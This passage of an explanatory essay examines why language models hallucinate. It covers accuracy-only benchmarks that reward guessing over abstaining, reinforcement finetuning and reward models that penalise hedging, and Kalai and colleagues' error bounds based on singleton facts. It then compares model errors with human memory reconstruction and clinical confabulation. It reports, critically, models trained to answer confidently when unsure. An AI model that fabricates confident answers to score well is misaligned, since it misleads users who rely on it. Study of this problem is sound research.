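Kalai and colleagues chose the leaderboards for their influence, so nine out of ten is not an estimate for language-model tests in general. One of the four leaderboards, HELM Capabilities, belongs to a Stanford project with hundreds of evaluations. Some of these reward "I don't know", but the survey covers only the tests on the project's main leaderboard. Still, the surveyed tests are the ones developers tend to advertise. Google and OpenAI, for example, have both published their models' results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

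### Two models, one test

A comparison of two of OpenAI's smaller models shows how much an accuracy score can leave out. OpenAI's post compares o4-mini with the newer GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison. In their second run, they told the models that only right answers would earn credit and to make their best guess if unsure.

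| Run | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Kalai and colleagues, scoring not stated | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Kalai and colleagues, scoring not stated | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Kalai and colleagues, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| Kalai and colleagues, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

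When the questions didn't mention scoring, o4-mini had the higher accuracy in both sets of results, even though it gave roughly three or more wrong answers for every right one. In the later run, a penalty of a twelfth of a point per error would have put GPT-5-mini ahead. With a full point off for each error, both models would have scored below zero, so even GPT-5-mini, the more cautious of the two, would have scored higher by leaving every question blank.

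GPT-5-mini's results before and after the instruction to guess resemble the two rounds of Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment in reverse. When it stopped abstaining, its right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by about 56. If the answers it had already given stayed much the same, fewer than one in ten of the answers it had held back were right, compared with 43% of those it had given. Its abstentions were far from random, but an accuracy score treated each one the same as a wrong answer.

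Three of the paper's four authors did this work at OpenAI, which made both models. OpenAI has an interest in an account that puts much of the blame on public benchmarks, and in a comparison that makes its newer model look better. The arithmetic is easy to check, though, and the code is public. A bigger limitation is that o4-mini and GPT-5-mini differ in many ways besides how often they abstain. The comparison shows that scoring by accuracy favours the model that guesses more, but it can't show why o4-mini guesses so much.

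### From test scores to training

Kalai and colleagues propose that evaluations influence hallucinations indirectly. Developers use test scores to choose data, architectures and training methods, so they tend to keep whatever raises the scores. They don't adjust a model's parameters according to its leaderboard position, and OpenAI's post says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

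In their February 2026 experiment, each of four leading models answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to about 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also made fewer errors and lost some accuracy. A developer who went by accuracy alone would reject the check in all four cases, even though it reduced errors. The experiment demonstrates the incentive, but it doesn't show that any company has rejected a change like this for that reason.

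Reinforcement finetuning provides more direct evidence because it trains models with the same right-or-wrong scoring that benchmarks use. A model attempts many problems with known solutions, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models in this way on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer, telling them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. The training could cut the models' refusal rate by more than 80%. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined to answer at most 1% of the unanswerable questions in each of three test sets, and no model declined more than 16% in any set.

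One of their examples shows a model answering instead of declining. In the original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. Shi and colleagues removed the words "starting with 1", which leaves too little information to find it. The trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers, worked correctly through the algebra from there, and answered 37.

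All the training problems had solutions, so declining never earned a reward, and the models may have learned that questions of this kind always have an answer. When Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, three of the four models declined most of the unanswerable test questions. This suggests that the models' earlier failure to decline came from the reward and the choice of problems, rather than from reinforcement finetuning itself. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a similar result for factual questions. Qwen3-8B, another small open model, rarely abstained, even on questions it got wrong, until the researchers changed the reward so that expressing uncertainty earned as much as a right answer. Neither result shows how the largest commercial models behave, since their developers use much more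 varied training.

### Why the answers sound so sure

Right-or-wrong grading rewards a model for answering, but not for sounding certain. A model could reply, "I'm only guessing, but perhaps 10 September", and score the same as if it had stated the date flatly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) makes this point formally. A reward that depends only on correctness ignores the model's stated confidence, so it neither encourages nor corrects overconfidence or underconfidence.

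Human judgement is a more likely source of the confident tone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model then scores the language model's answers during training. If people prefer confident answers, the reward model will learn to give them higher scores, and the language model will learn to produce more of them.

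The earlier evidence for this is suggestive. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, the paper's only author from outside OpenAI, cites the company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and later training reduced both its hallucinations and its calibration. But that training changed many things at once, so the drop in calibration can't be attributed to raters' preferences. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) provides more direct evidence. It traces models' overconfidence to training on human feedback and finds that the people who judged the answers were biased against expressions of uncertainty. It also finds that users rely heavily on a chatbot's answer even when its confidence is only implicit. The study covered only English and recruited participants only in the United States.

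In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five recent reward models, including the top scorer on a leading reward-model benchmark, still have this bias. They used questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and worded each answer in two ways, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

A good reward model should rank an unhedged right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and an unhedged wrong answer last. But all five reward models scored unhedged wrong answers significantly higher than hedged ones. Their accuracy in choosing a right answer over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. Training on these scores would reward a language model for dropping the hedge, whether or not its answer was right.

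The reward models apparently had some information about which answers should be hedged, but a general bias toward direct answers masked it. Fein and colleagues found a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from plain ones, and they removed it. Each reward model then tended to score plain answers higher on questions where it could identify the right answer, and hedged answers higher on questions where it couldn't.

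This is good evidence that the bias persisted into 2026, at least in openly available reward models. Those that large companies use internally may be more or less biased. Fein and colleagues tested hedging rather than abstention, but a reward model that marks down "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's Canberra" would probably mark down a bare "I don't know" too.

### What users want

Raters may prefer confident answers because users do, in which case a company that trains its chatbot to please raters is giving users what they want. People ask questions to get answers, and many would think a chatbot was broken if it declined 63% of factual questions, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA. A guess can also be useful when it is easy to check. Someone trying to remember a film title loses very little by hearing a wrong one.

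But a user who rates an answer often can't tell whether it is right, which may be why they asked, so their rating reflects how helpful the answer seemed at the time. A confident wrong answer seems more helpful than "I don't know" until the user acts on it, and by then they have already rated it. OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, but such ratings would reward the opposite.

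A harder problem is that an error is much worse than a blank in some cases and only slightly worse in others, and users rarely say which applies. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, and that overstating the limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student revise. No single penalty suits all these cases, since taking off one point for every error would be too strict for the acronym and far too lenient for the weight limit.

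People rarely tell each other the penalty for a wrong answer either, but they still adjust how carefully they answer. Petrocelli's participants took more care for a hostile professor, although nobody had told them what would happen if they made a mistake. A chatbot often has less information about the stakes. "What does PGGB stand for?" might come from someone idly curious or from someone about to buy shares in a fund. The chatbot could sensibly ask where the user had seen the letters, but a grader that marks answers only as right or wrong would give that reply a zero too.

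## Why the gap is filled with something plausible

A reward for guessing can explain why someone answers without knowing, but not why the answer sounds right. ChatGPT's "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" consists of real technical terms with the right initials. In a preprint that OpenAI released in September 2025, researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Llama "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", and DeepSeek "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning". All three got the title and the year wrong, but any of these titles could easily belong to a real computer science dissertation.

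### Memory as reconstruction

People also fill gaps in memory with familiar material. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described this in *Remembering* (1932). He had people read a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", twice and write it down from memory about 15 minutes later. Many wrote it down again after weeks or months, and a few did so years later.

In the tale, two young men go to a river to hunt seals and meet warriors in a canoe, who ask them to join a raid. One refuses. The other goes along, and during the fighting a warrior says that the young man is wounded. The young man doesn't feel sick, and he decides that the warriors are ghosts. He goes home and tells his story, and when the sun rises something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

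Bartlett's readers shortened the tale and made it more ordinary. Canoes became boats, and hunting seals became fishing. Many readers lost track of the ghosts or explained them away, and the "something black" turned into foam at the mouth or the man's departing soul. Readers also supplied reasons for events that the original leaves unconnected.

These errors mostly made the story more like those English readers were used to, whereas random errors would sometimes have made it stranger. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild what they read when they recall it, rather than retrieve a stored copy. They keep a general impression and a few striking details, and fill in the rest from a schema, his word for organised knowledge from past experience.

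Bartlett gave few figures and didn't press his readers to be accurate. Gauld and Stephenson found in 1967 that people made considerably fewer errors when pressed, so Bartlett's readers may have knowingly made up some of the details. Brewer and Treyens published an experiment in 1981 that is harder to explain this way. They had students wait briefly in a room furnished as a graduate student's office, then asked them in another room what the first room had contained. Nearly a third remembered books, although there were none. In most such offices they would have been right. It is sensible to rebuild a memory from general knowledge because that knowledge is usually correct, and when it is wrong, few people would notice the error.

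### Learning the form without the fact

A language model can learn what kind of fact belongs in a sentence without learning the fact itself. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates this with a sentence about Alexa Wilkins eating a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A model that predicts text well will suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", which can be useful to someone typing on a phone. The same probabilities can generate whole sentences about who ate what, where and why. Nearly all of these would be false, because vastly more such sentences are possible than are true.

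Pretraining rewards a model for getting the form of a text right. A date nearly always follows the words "Adam Kalai was born on", so a model that expects one will predict text well, whether or not its training data included his birthday. People seldom begin a sentence this way and then admit that they don't know the date, so the model learns to give that ending a low probability.

Some researchers think models make things up because they write one word at a time, which can commit them to a sentence that they cannot finish truthfully. Kalai and Vempala grant that this may matter in practice because models have limited computing power, but argue that it makes no statistical difference. One can rewrite any set of probabilities for whole documents as probabilities for each next word, so a model that composed whole documents at once would have the same problem.

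A model has to be fairly good at language before its errors become plausible. Trigram models, an older kind that predicts each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated word by word. Kalai and Vempala point out that hallucination was still not a major problem for these models, because they mostly produced gibberish.

### Why writing is harder than judging

To work out how often a model must be wrong, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. A language model can do both, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and one can treat a high probability as "valid" and a low one as "invalid". They prove that a calibrated model that is bad at judging validity must also be bad at writing valid statements.

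The proof starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts and errors. |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| the number of errors. The source of the training text contains no errors. In the judging test, which they call Is-It-Valid, half the statements come from that source and half are errors picked at random. The model counts a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Theorem 1 sets a minimum for the share of the model's own statements that are errors:

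error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The misclassification rate is the share of the judging test that the model gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the texts it rates above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the source.

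The factor of two comes from separating the false statements that the model rates too high from the true ones that it rates too low. If the model rates a false statement above the threshold, it writes that statement with probability greater than 1/|E|. The same statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the judging errors.

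Now suppose the model gives low ratings to true statements that make up 10% of the source and therefore 5% of the judging test. If the model is calibrated, about 10% of its own output must also be low-rated texts. Very little of that can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each low-rated one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, nearly 10% of the output, must be errors.

To illustrate these terms, suppose the source always gives a woman's correct birthday, but the training sample never mentions her. The two valid replies are the correct date and "I don't know", and the other 364 dates are wrong.

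| What the model does | Misclassification rate | δ | Minimum from Theorem 1 | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every date an equal chance | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always gives the right date, by luck | 0% | 0 | None | 0% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 50.1% | 1 | None | 100% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | None | 0% |

When the model spreads its guesses evenly, the theorem gives its error rate almost exactly. A model that always names the same wrong date is always wrong, but it is so badly calibrated that the theorem sets no minimum error rate for it. The model that always abstains is also too badly calibrated for the theorem to set a minimum, because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than that answer appears in the source, which makes δ large.

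Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. It lowers the loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to text that occurs. If the model gave its highly rated texts too much probability in total, scaling all their probabilities down would reduce the loss, and if it gave them too little, scaling them up would. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the loss under this scaling, so δ should be close to zero in a well-trained model that is flexible enough to make the adjustment. This is a weak form of calibration, which even a model that gave every text the same probability would have.

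Models write plausible text because spelling, grammar and the words that usually follow "was born on" have patterns they can learn. Theorem 1 doesn't explain this, since it assumes a set of plausible texts from the start. It shows that a model that matches the frequencies in its source will produce falsehoods wherever it can't distinguish true statements from false ones.

### Facts that appear only once

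No pattern reveals an ordinary person's birthday, so a model can't work out birthdays missing from its training data. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate them, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species she saw. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species she hasn't recorded is about 20%. A sample with many items that appear only once has probably missed many others.

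Kalai and Vempala were the first to use this estimate to derive a minimum hallucination rate. They considered models that generate statements without a prompt and never abstain. The minimum is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration and two usually small corrections. For example, if half of all posts about people's lunches appeared only once, a calibrated model would make up about half of its statements about lunch.

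Kalai and colleagues extend this result to questions and abstentions. In their setting, each question has one right answer, which chance picks independently of all the others. Each of the N training examples contains a question with either its right answer or an abstention. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N. By Theorem 3, any training algorithm produces a model for which, with a probability of at least 99%,

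error rate ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 above it is the number of valid replies to each question, the right answer and an abstention. The third term allows for chance, because the singleton rate only estimates what is missing, and this term shrinks roughly as 1/√N. The last term is miscalibration, as before.

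A birthday missing from the data can't have influenced the model, so the proof can treat the date as if it were picked at random after training. The model should therefore do no better than a coin toss in the judging test. Doubling that 50% misclassification rate, as in Theorem 1, gives an error rate close to 100% on the missing birthdays. The share of questions whose answers are missing is close to sr, so the overall error rate must be about sr or more.

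Suppose that the singleton rate for birthdays is 20% and N is 100 million. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, so the third term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 0.0146. The minimum is

0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18,

or about 18%, less δ. With only 1,000 examples, the third term is about 2.4 and the minimum is about −222%. Every model meets that, so the theorem is uninformative.

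| Training examples (N) | Third term | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | None |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.0146 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.0017 | 19.3% |

No theorem could set a much higher minimum error rate for calibrated models. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorises every answer in its data. When the data don't answer a question, it abstains as often as the source does on that question and otherwise picks a possible answer at random. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, they can guarantee an error rate of at most about 20.1%.

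This learner gets every singleton right. All its errors are about birthdays that never appeared in the data, and the singletons only indicate how many of those there are. The learner also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough. Where "I don't know" appears in that text doesn't depend on what a particular model is missing. If the text usually answers a question, a calibrated model will usually answer it too, whether or not it has the answer.

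The 20% is only an illustration, since Kalai and colleagues don't measure the singleton rate of any real training set. The rate is clearly near zero for some kinds of facts, such as country capitals, which appear repeatedly in training text. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and Vempala suggest that unremarkable facts in public meeting notes may appear only once. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

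### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), using data whose singleton rate they could control. Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, which listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0 to about 50%.

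A bigram model gets its plausible content from real records. After a director's name, it picks a genre that followed that name in a real record. If the genre is "drama", it then picks the year of some drama, which may be by a different director. Every pair of neighbouring items in the new record comes from a true record, but the whole record can still be false.

A hallucination rate of 50% at a singleton rate of 100% doesn't contradict the theory, because miscalibration also rose and the formula subtracts it. But Miao and Kearns used the formula as a guide and didn't strictly test it, so their results support the predicted direction of the effect more than its exact size.

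Miao and Kearns also trained four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. These models also hallucinated more when more of the facts appeared only once. The researchers then deliberately made the models miscalibrated by repeating some of the training examples. Repeating 5% of them ten times near the end of training cut the smaller T5 model's hallucination rate by about 40%. They think this made the model more likely to state facts it had learned with high confidence. But its accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, when it would have kept improving without the repetition.

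Late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more instead of less. Repeating examples early in training reduced their hallucinations, but only by 8 to 10%. GPT-2 is closer in design to today's chatbots than T5 is, so the 40% reduction may be a poor guide to how repetition would affect chatbots.

Kalai and colleagues cite the study as largely confirming their theory. The journal lists the study's reviewers as "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech, whose initials and affiliations match those of Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. An independent test on larger models would be stronger evidence.

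### Errors with other causes

The singleton rate does not explain invented references well, although they are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited made-up cases. Authors want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites often appears on a personal website, in a CV and in several indexes. Few references should therefore be singletons, and there is no statistical reason why a pretrained model must invent them.

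This doesn't contradict Theorem 3, which sets only a minimum for errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the errors may come from how models store references. A neural network has to fit them into the same parameters as everything else, which makes it less reliable than a database of titles. If so, letting a model look up references in a database should help, even if the database contains nothing beyond the model's training data.

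Letter counting goes wrong for a different reason. In tests reported in the OpenAI preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, and some answers were as high as 7. The question contains all the information the model needs, but the model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

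Theorem 1 covers errors like these because a model that represents a problem badly will also be bad at classifying answers to it as right or wrong. Suppose a trigram model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" with either "her mind" or "his mind". It uses only the last two words, "out of", so it treats the two sentences alike. If they are equally common, it will be wrong half the time, no matter how much training text it has.

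### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can avoid hallucinating, for reasons unrelated to rare facts. They count any difference between a model's output and the one correct output as a hallucination. Their proof uses a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

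Given a numbered list of models and a numbered list of all possible questions, we can make up the correct answers so that every model gets at least one question wrong. The correct answer to question 1 can be anything except model 1's reply, the correct answer to question 2 anything except model 2's reply, and so on. If each correct answer instead differs from the replies of all the models up to that question's number, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

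This proof is hard to apply to real chatbots because its correct answers are chosen so that the models get them wrong. It gives no reason to think that the answers to real questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, have this property.

Xu and colleagues have a stronger case when a problem needs more computation than a model can do. One of their examples is listing every string of a given length that uses only two letters. Adding one letter to the length doubles the number of strings, so any model whose running time grows more slowly than that will eventually fail. But it doesn't have to hallucinate, because it could reply that the list is too long.

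Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that models must fail on infinitely many questions but argue that this matters little in practice, because an infinite set of questions can still be extremely rare. For example, there are infinitely many questions more than a million words long, but hardly anyone will ever ask one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes.

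"Enough" training data may be an enormous amount. Kalai and Vempala's result assumes that the training data come from the same distribution that the model has to match, although Suzuki and colleagues set it aside because they take it to apply when the two distributions differ. The models in the result hallucinate because the sample is too small to include every fact. More data won't necessarily lower the singleton rate either, since Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appear only once, even as the sample grows.

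A simpler objection to the claim that hallucination is inevitable is that a model can decline to answer. The OpenAI preprint describes a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers the questions in the database, does well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. If the database is accurate, the system never hallucinates.

Xu and colleagues define hallucination formally in a way that would include "I don't know" whenever the correct output is something else, which isn't how people normally use the word. In their discussion, they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They limit their claim to models that eventually answer a question outside their training data, and they exempt those that use outside databases or tools. But if the database and calculator were built into the model, it could answer sums it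 hadn't been trained on, and their theorem would imply that it hallucinates in some "formal world". Some of its correct answers, perhaps 3 + 8 = 11, would have to be wrong in that world.

Kalai and Vempala, despite their title, also warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Their result and Theorem 3 apply to calibrated models, and developers can train a model further so that abstentions are more common in its output than in its training text. This increases δ and so lowers the minimum error rate. The system with the database and calculator takes abstention to an extreme, and would be nearly useless in conversation. But it has an advantage over a neural network in deciding when to abstain, because if a question isn't in the database, the search finds nothing and the system can then say "I don't know".

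## Brain damage and the failure to notice missing knowledge

A search of human memory, unlike a search of a database, rarely gives a clear sign that nothing was found. Someone who has forgotten last Tuesday's dinner will probably still think of several other dinners, and then has to recognise that none of them was Tuesday's. Some people with brain damage can't reliably do this. They may describe a dinner from years ago as last night's, or try to leave the hospital for a job they no longer have.

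### From wrong answers to wrong actions

Clinicians usually divide confabulations into provoked and spontaneous ones, terms that the psychiatrist Michael Kopelman defined in 1987. Patients produce provoked confabulations in reply to questions. Kopelman considered these a normal response to a poor memory, and healthy people occasionally produce them too. Spontaneous confabulations come unprompted, and he attributed them to frontal-lobe damage combined with amnesia.

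Armin Schnider, a neurologist in Geneva, makes finer distinctions. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes four forms:

| Form | What the patient does |
|---|---|
| Simple provoked | Adds wrong items in a memory test |
| Momentary | Says something false in conversation or in reply to a question |
| Behaviourally spontaneous | Acts on ideas that don't fit the present, and is confused about the time, the place and their own situation |
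| Fantastic | Tells wholly implausible stories, usually during severe confusion, dementia or psychosis |

Clinicians report momentary confabulations more often than any other kind. Schnider treats the behaviourally spontaneous form as a special case of these, in which patients also act on what they say. One of his patients, a retired psychiatrist, was convinced that she worked at the clinic treating her and repeatedly left therapy sessions to see her own patients. Another, a young lawyer with brain inflammation, searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court.

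The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described such behaviour more than a century ago in malnourished heavy drinkers. The syndrome named after him results from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). Today, clinicians most often see behaviourally spontaneous confabulation after a head injury, brain inflammation, or a ruptured aneurysm (a bulge in the wall of a blood vessel) of the anterior communicating artery. This artery lies beneath the frontal lobes, and the rupture can damage the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes.

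*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes C, a 61-year-old man who admitted to drinking a bottle of whisky a day. A neighbour had found him collapsed on the pavement. It was the early 2000s, but C said it was 1976 and he was 42. After about ten weeks in hospital, he said he had been there for two days. He said he hadn't seen his brother for a long time because his brother had emigrated, but his brother visited him every week.

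### Are patients covering up a gap?

C's story about his brother looks like an attempt to make sense of visits he couldn't remember. Bonhoeffer recognised a "confabulation of embarrassment" as early as 1901, according to the review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*. On this theory, a patient notices a gap in his memory, is embarrassed that he can't answer, and covers it with something plausible, perhaps partly on purpose.

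Confabulating patients usually say they don't know when asked something that hardly anyone could answer, just as healthy people do. Gianfranco Dalla Barba, a memory researcher in Paris, asked patients questions such as "What did you do on March 13, 1985?" He and Valentina La Corte report the result in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*. If patients wanted to fill every gap, they should have invented answers to these questions too.

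The question about 1985 comes from Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery, which has 165 questions in 11 groups of 15. The groups cover basic facts about the patient, events in the patient's life, the current time and place, the meanings of words, public events from different periods, and the personal and public future. "I don't know" is the correct answer in two of the groups, one about the patient's own past and the other about facts such as what Marilyn Monroe's father did.

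Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues, in *A longitudinal study of confabulation*, gave the battery to 13 patients with amnesia and severe confabulation and to 13 healthy people of similar age and education. They tested the patients again about a year later. The patients gave 471 confabulated answers the first time and 396 the second, about a fifth of all their answers. The drop was not statistically significant. The healthy people confabulated only occasionally.

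The patients confabulated most about events in their own lives. They did best on basic facts about themselves, such as their date of birth, and about as well on questions for which "I don't know" was the correct answer. They still invented some answers to those questions, more often than when defining words or giving the time and place. The low count for time and place is partly due to the scoring. For example, giving a year that was off by four counted as an error but not a confabulation, because the cut-off was five years.

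Some patients make up answers when asked what they did on a particular day in 1985. *Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?* (Dalla Barba, 2009) describes LM, a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome who did this consistently and also answered questions such as what LM was wearing on the first day of summer in 1979. Dalla Barba found no specific cognitive deficit or unusual brain damage that could explain this. The patient C also confabulated more than usual on questions of this kind, as did an earlier patient of Kopelman's. For example, C said he had worked as an aircraft technician the previous year, but he had held that job 30 years earlier.

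These patients seem to be exceptions. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2020) describes two people with Alzheimer's disease who both confabulated but correctly said "I don't know" to all 30 of these questions. One of them, a 77-year-old woman, would look at pictures of foreign cities and describe trips there that she had never made. When doctors asked why she had no photographs of these trips, she gave an explanation.

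The question about 1985 is a better test of a general urge to fill gaps than of embarrassment, because people are not ashamed of forgetting an ordinary day decades ago. A patient might admit to forgetting that day and still invent an answer about yesterday, which he knows he should remember. Schnider accepts that gap-filling or embarrassment appears to explain some momentary confabulations, but in his group's studies neither was associated with behaviourally spontaneous confabulation or with disorientation. He suggests that gap-filling may still shape what these patients say, and perhaps why they talk about it, but a wish to avoid embarrassment is unlikely to explain why a retired psychiatrist left her therapy session to look for patients.

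A related theory is that patients confabulate to make their situation seem better. Their stories are often pleasant, but researchers have also recorded dark ones.

### When nobody checks the first idea

Moscovitch's theory puts the fault in how patients search their memories and check the results. A question first brings to mind, without effort, whatever the person most strongly associates with it. If that isn't enough, the person searches deliberately, for instance by working out a date from other events, and checks whether the result makes sense. After frontal-lobe damage, this deliberate searching and checking fails, and the patient accepts the first idea as a memory.

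This theory can explain why patients confabulate about some gaps and not others. For most people, 13 March 1985 brings nothing in particular to mind, so there is no wrong idea to accept. A question about yesterday usually brings a typical day to mind. A healthy person who pictured having gone to the office would notice that they were in a hospital bed and discard the idea.

Schnider's group compared patients with similarly severe amnesia and found no difference between those who confabulated and those who did not on tests of planning and self-control. In the study of 13 patients, four did poorly on a test of frontal-lobe function, but none of the four confabulated more than the others. These results are strong evidence against explaining confabulation as a general frontal-lobe deficit in planning and self-control. They are weaker evidence against Moscovitch's explanation, because tasks like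 sorting cards by changing rules are very different from checking a memory.

Marcia Johnson and her colleagues proposed that patients who confabulate fail at a more specific check, which is working out whether a memory comes from a real event or from something they imagined. But when the researchers compared a confabulating patient with patients who had frontal lobe damage and didn't confabulate, the confabulating patient did as badly at this as the others. The failure may contribute to confabulation, but it can't be enough to cause it.

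Dalla Barba and La Corte also object to checking theories in principle. They argue that such theories treat the frontal lobes like a little person in the head who already knows which memories are true and passes only those on to consciousness. But the brain could check a memory without already knowing whether it is true, by comparing it with other things the person knows. Anyone who heard that a man married for four months had four grown children could make the same kind of comparison. The objection does apply to theories that don't specify what the check compares.

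### Confusing a habit with an event

In Dalla Barba's own theory, the experiences stored in the brain carry no dates. "Temporal consciousness" places them in a person's past, present or future. Dalla Barba and La Corte locate it in the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that is essential for remembering events. Temporal consciousness normally works with the faint traces of particular events. In a confabulating patient, those traces are missing or out of reach, so it works with the much stronger traces of routines, and the patient experiences a habit as a particular event. When asked about yesterday, he says he went to work and had dinner at home.

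Dalla Barba and La Corte describe an experiment in which Serra and colleagues tested whether patients confuse things that happened often with things that happened once. Participants studied some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients tended to judge that they had seen the repeated items only once, but amnesic patients who didn't confabulate didn't make this mistake.

The patients' answers to the battery also fit the theory, at least in part. Three raters sorted the confabulations by type:

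| Type of confabulation | First test | About a year later |
|---|---|---|
| A habit, or a well-known public event, given in place of the specific one | 37% | 36% |
| A real event, moved to another time or place | 19% | 19% |
| A plausible story with no recognisable source | 18% | 20% |
| A mix-up with a related event or another family member | 18% | 20% |

Bizarre confabulations were rare, and patients confabulated more about their own past, present and future than about public facts. Habits were the largest group, as the theory predicts, but they made up only just over a third of the confabulations. Dalla Barba and La Corte suggest that when no habit fits, a partly damaged hippocampus produces the best available explanation of the patient's situation, which brings the theory closer to gap-filling.

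The patients' confabulations were also fairly stable. When patients confabulated the first time they were asked a question, they did so again about 45% of the time, and 73% of those repeat confabulations were of the same type as the first. Patients who made up answers at random would probably have been less consistent.

The theory explains answers to the question about 1985 less well. If a patient can present a working day as yesterday, he could just as well present one as 13 March 1985, when he quite possibly did go to work, but most patients don't. Dalla Barba proposes that LM's temporal consciousness had expanded beyond the limits seen in other confabulating patients, but this describes LM's answers more than it explains them. Moscovitch's theory at least gives a reason for the usual pattern, since a remote date brings little to mind.

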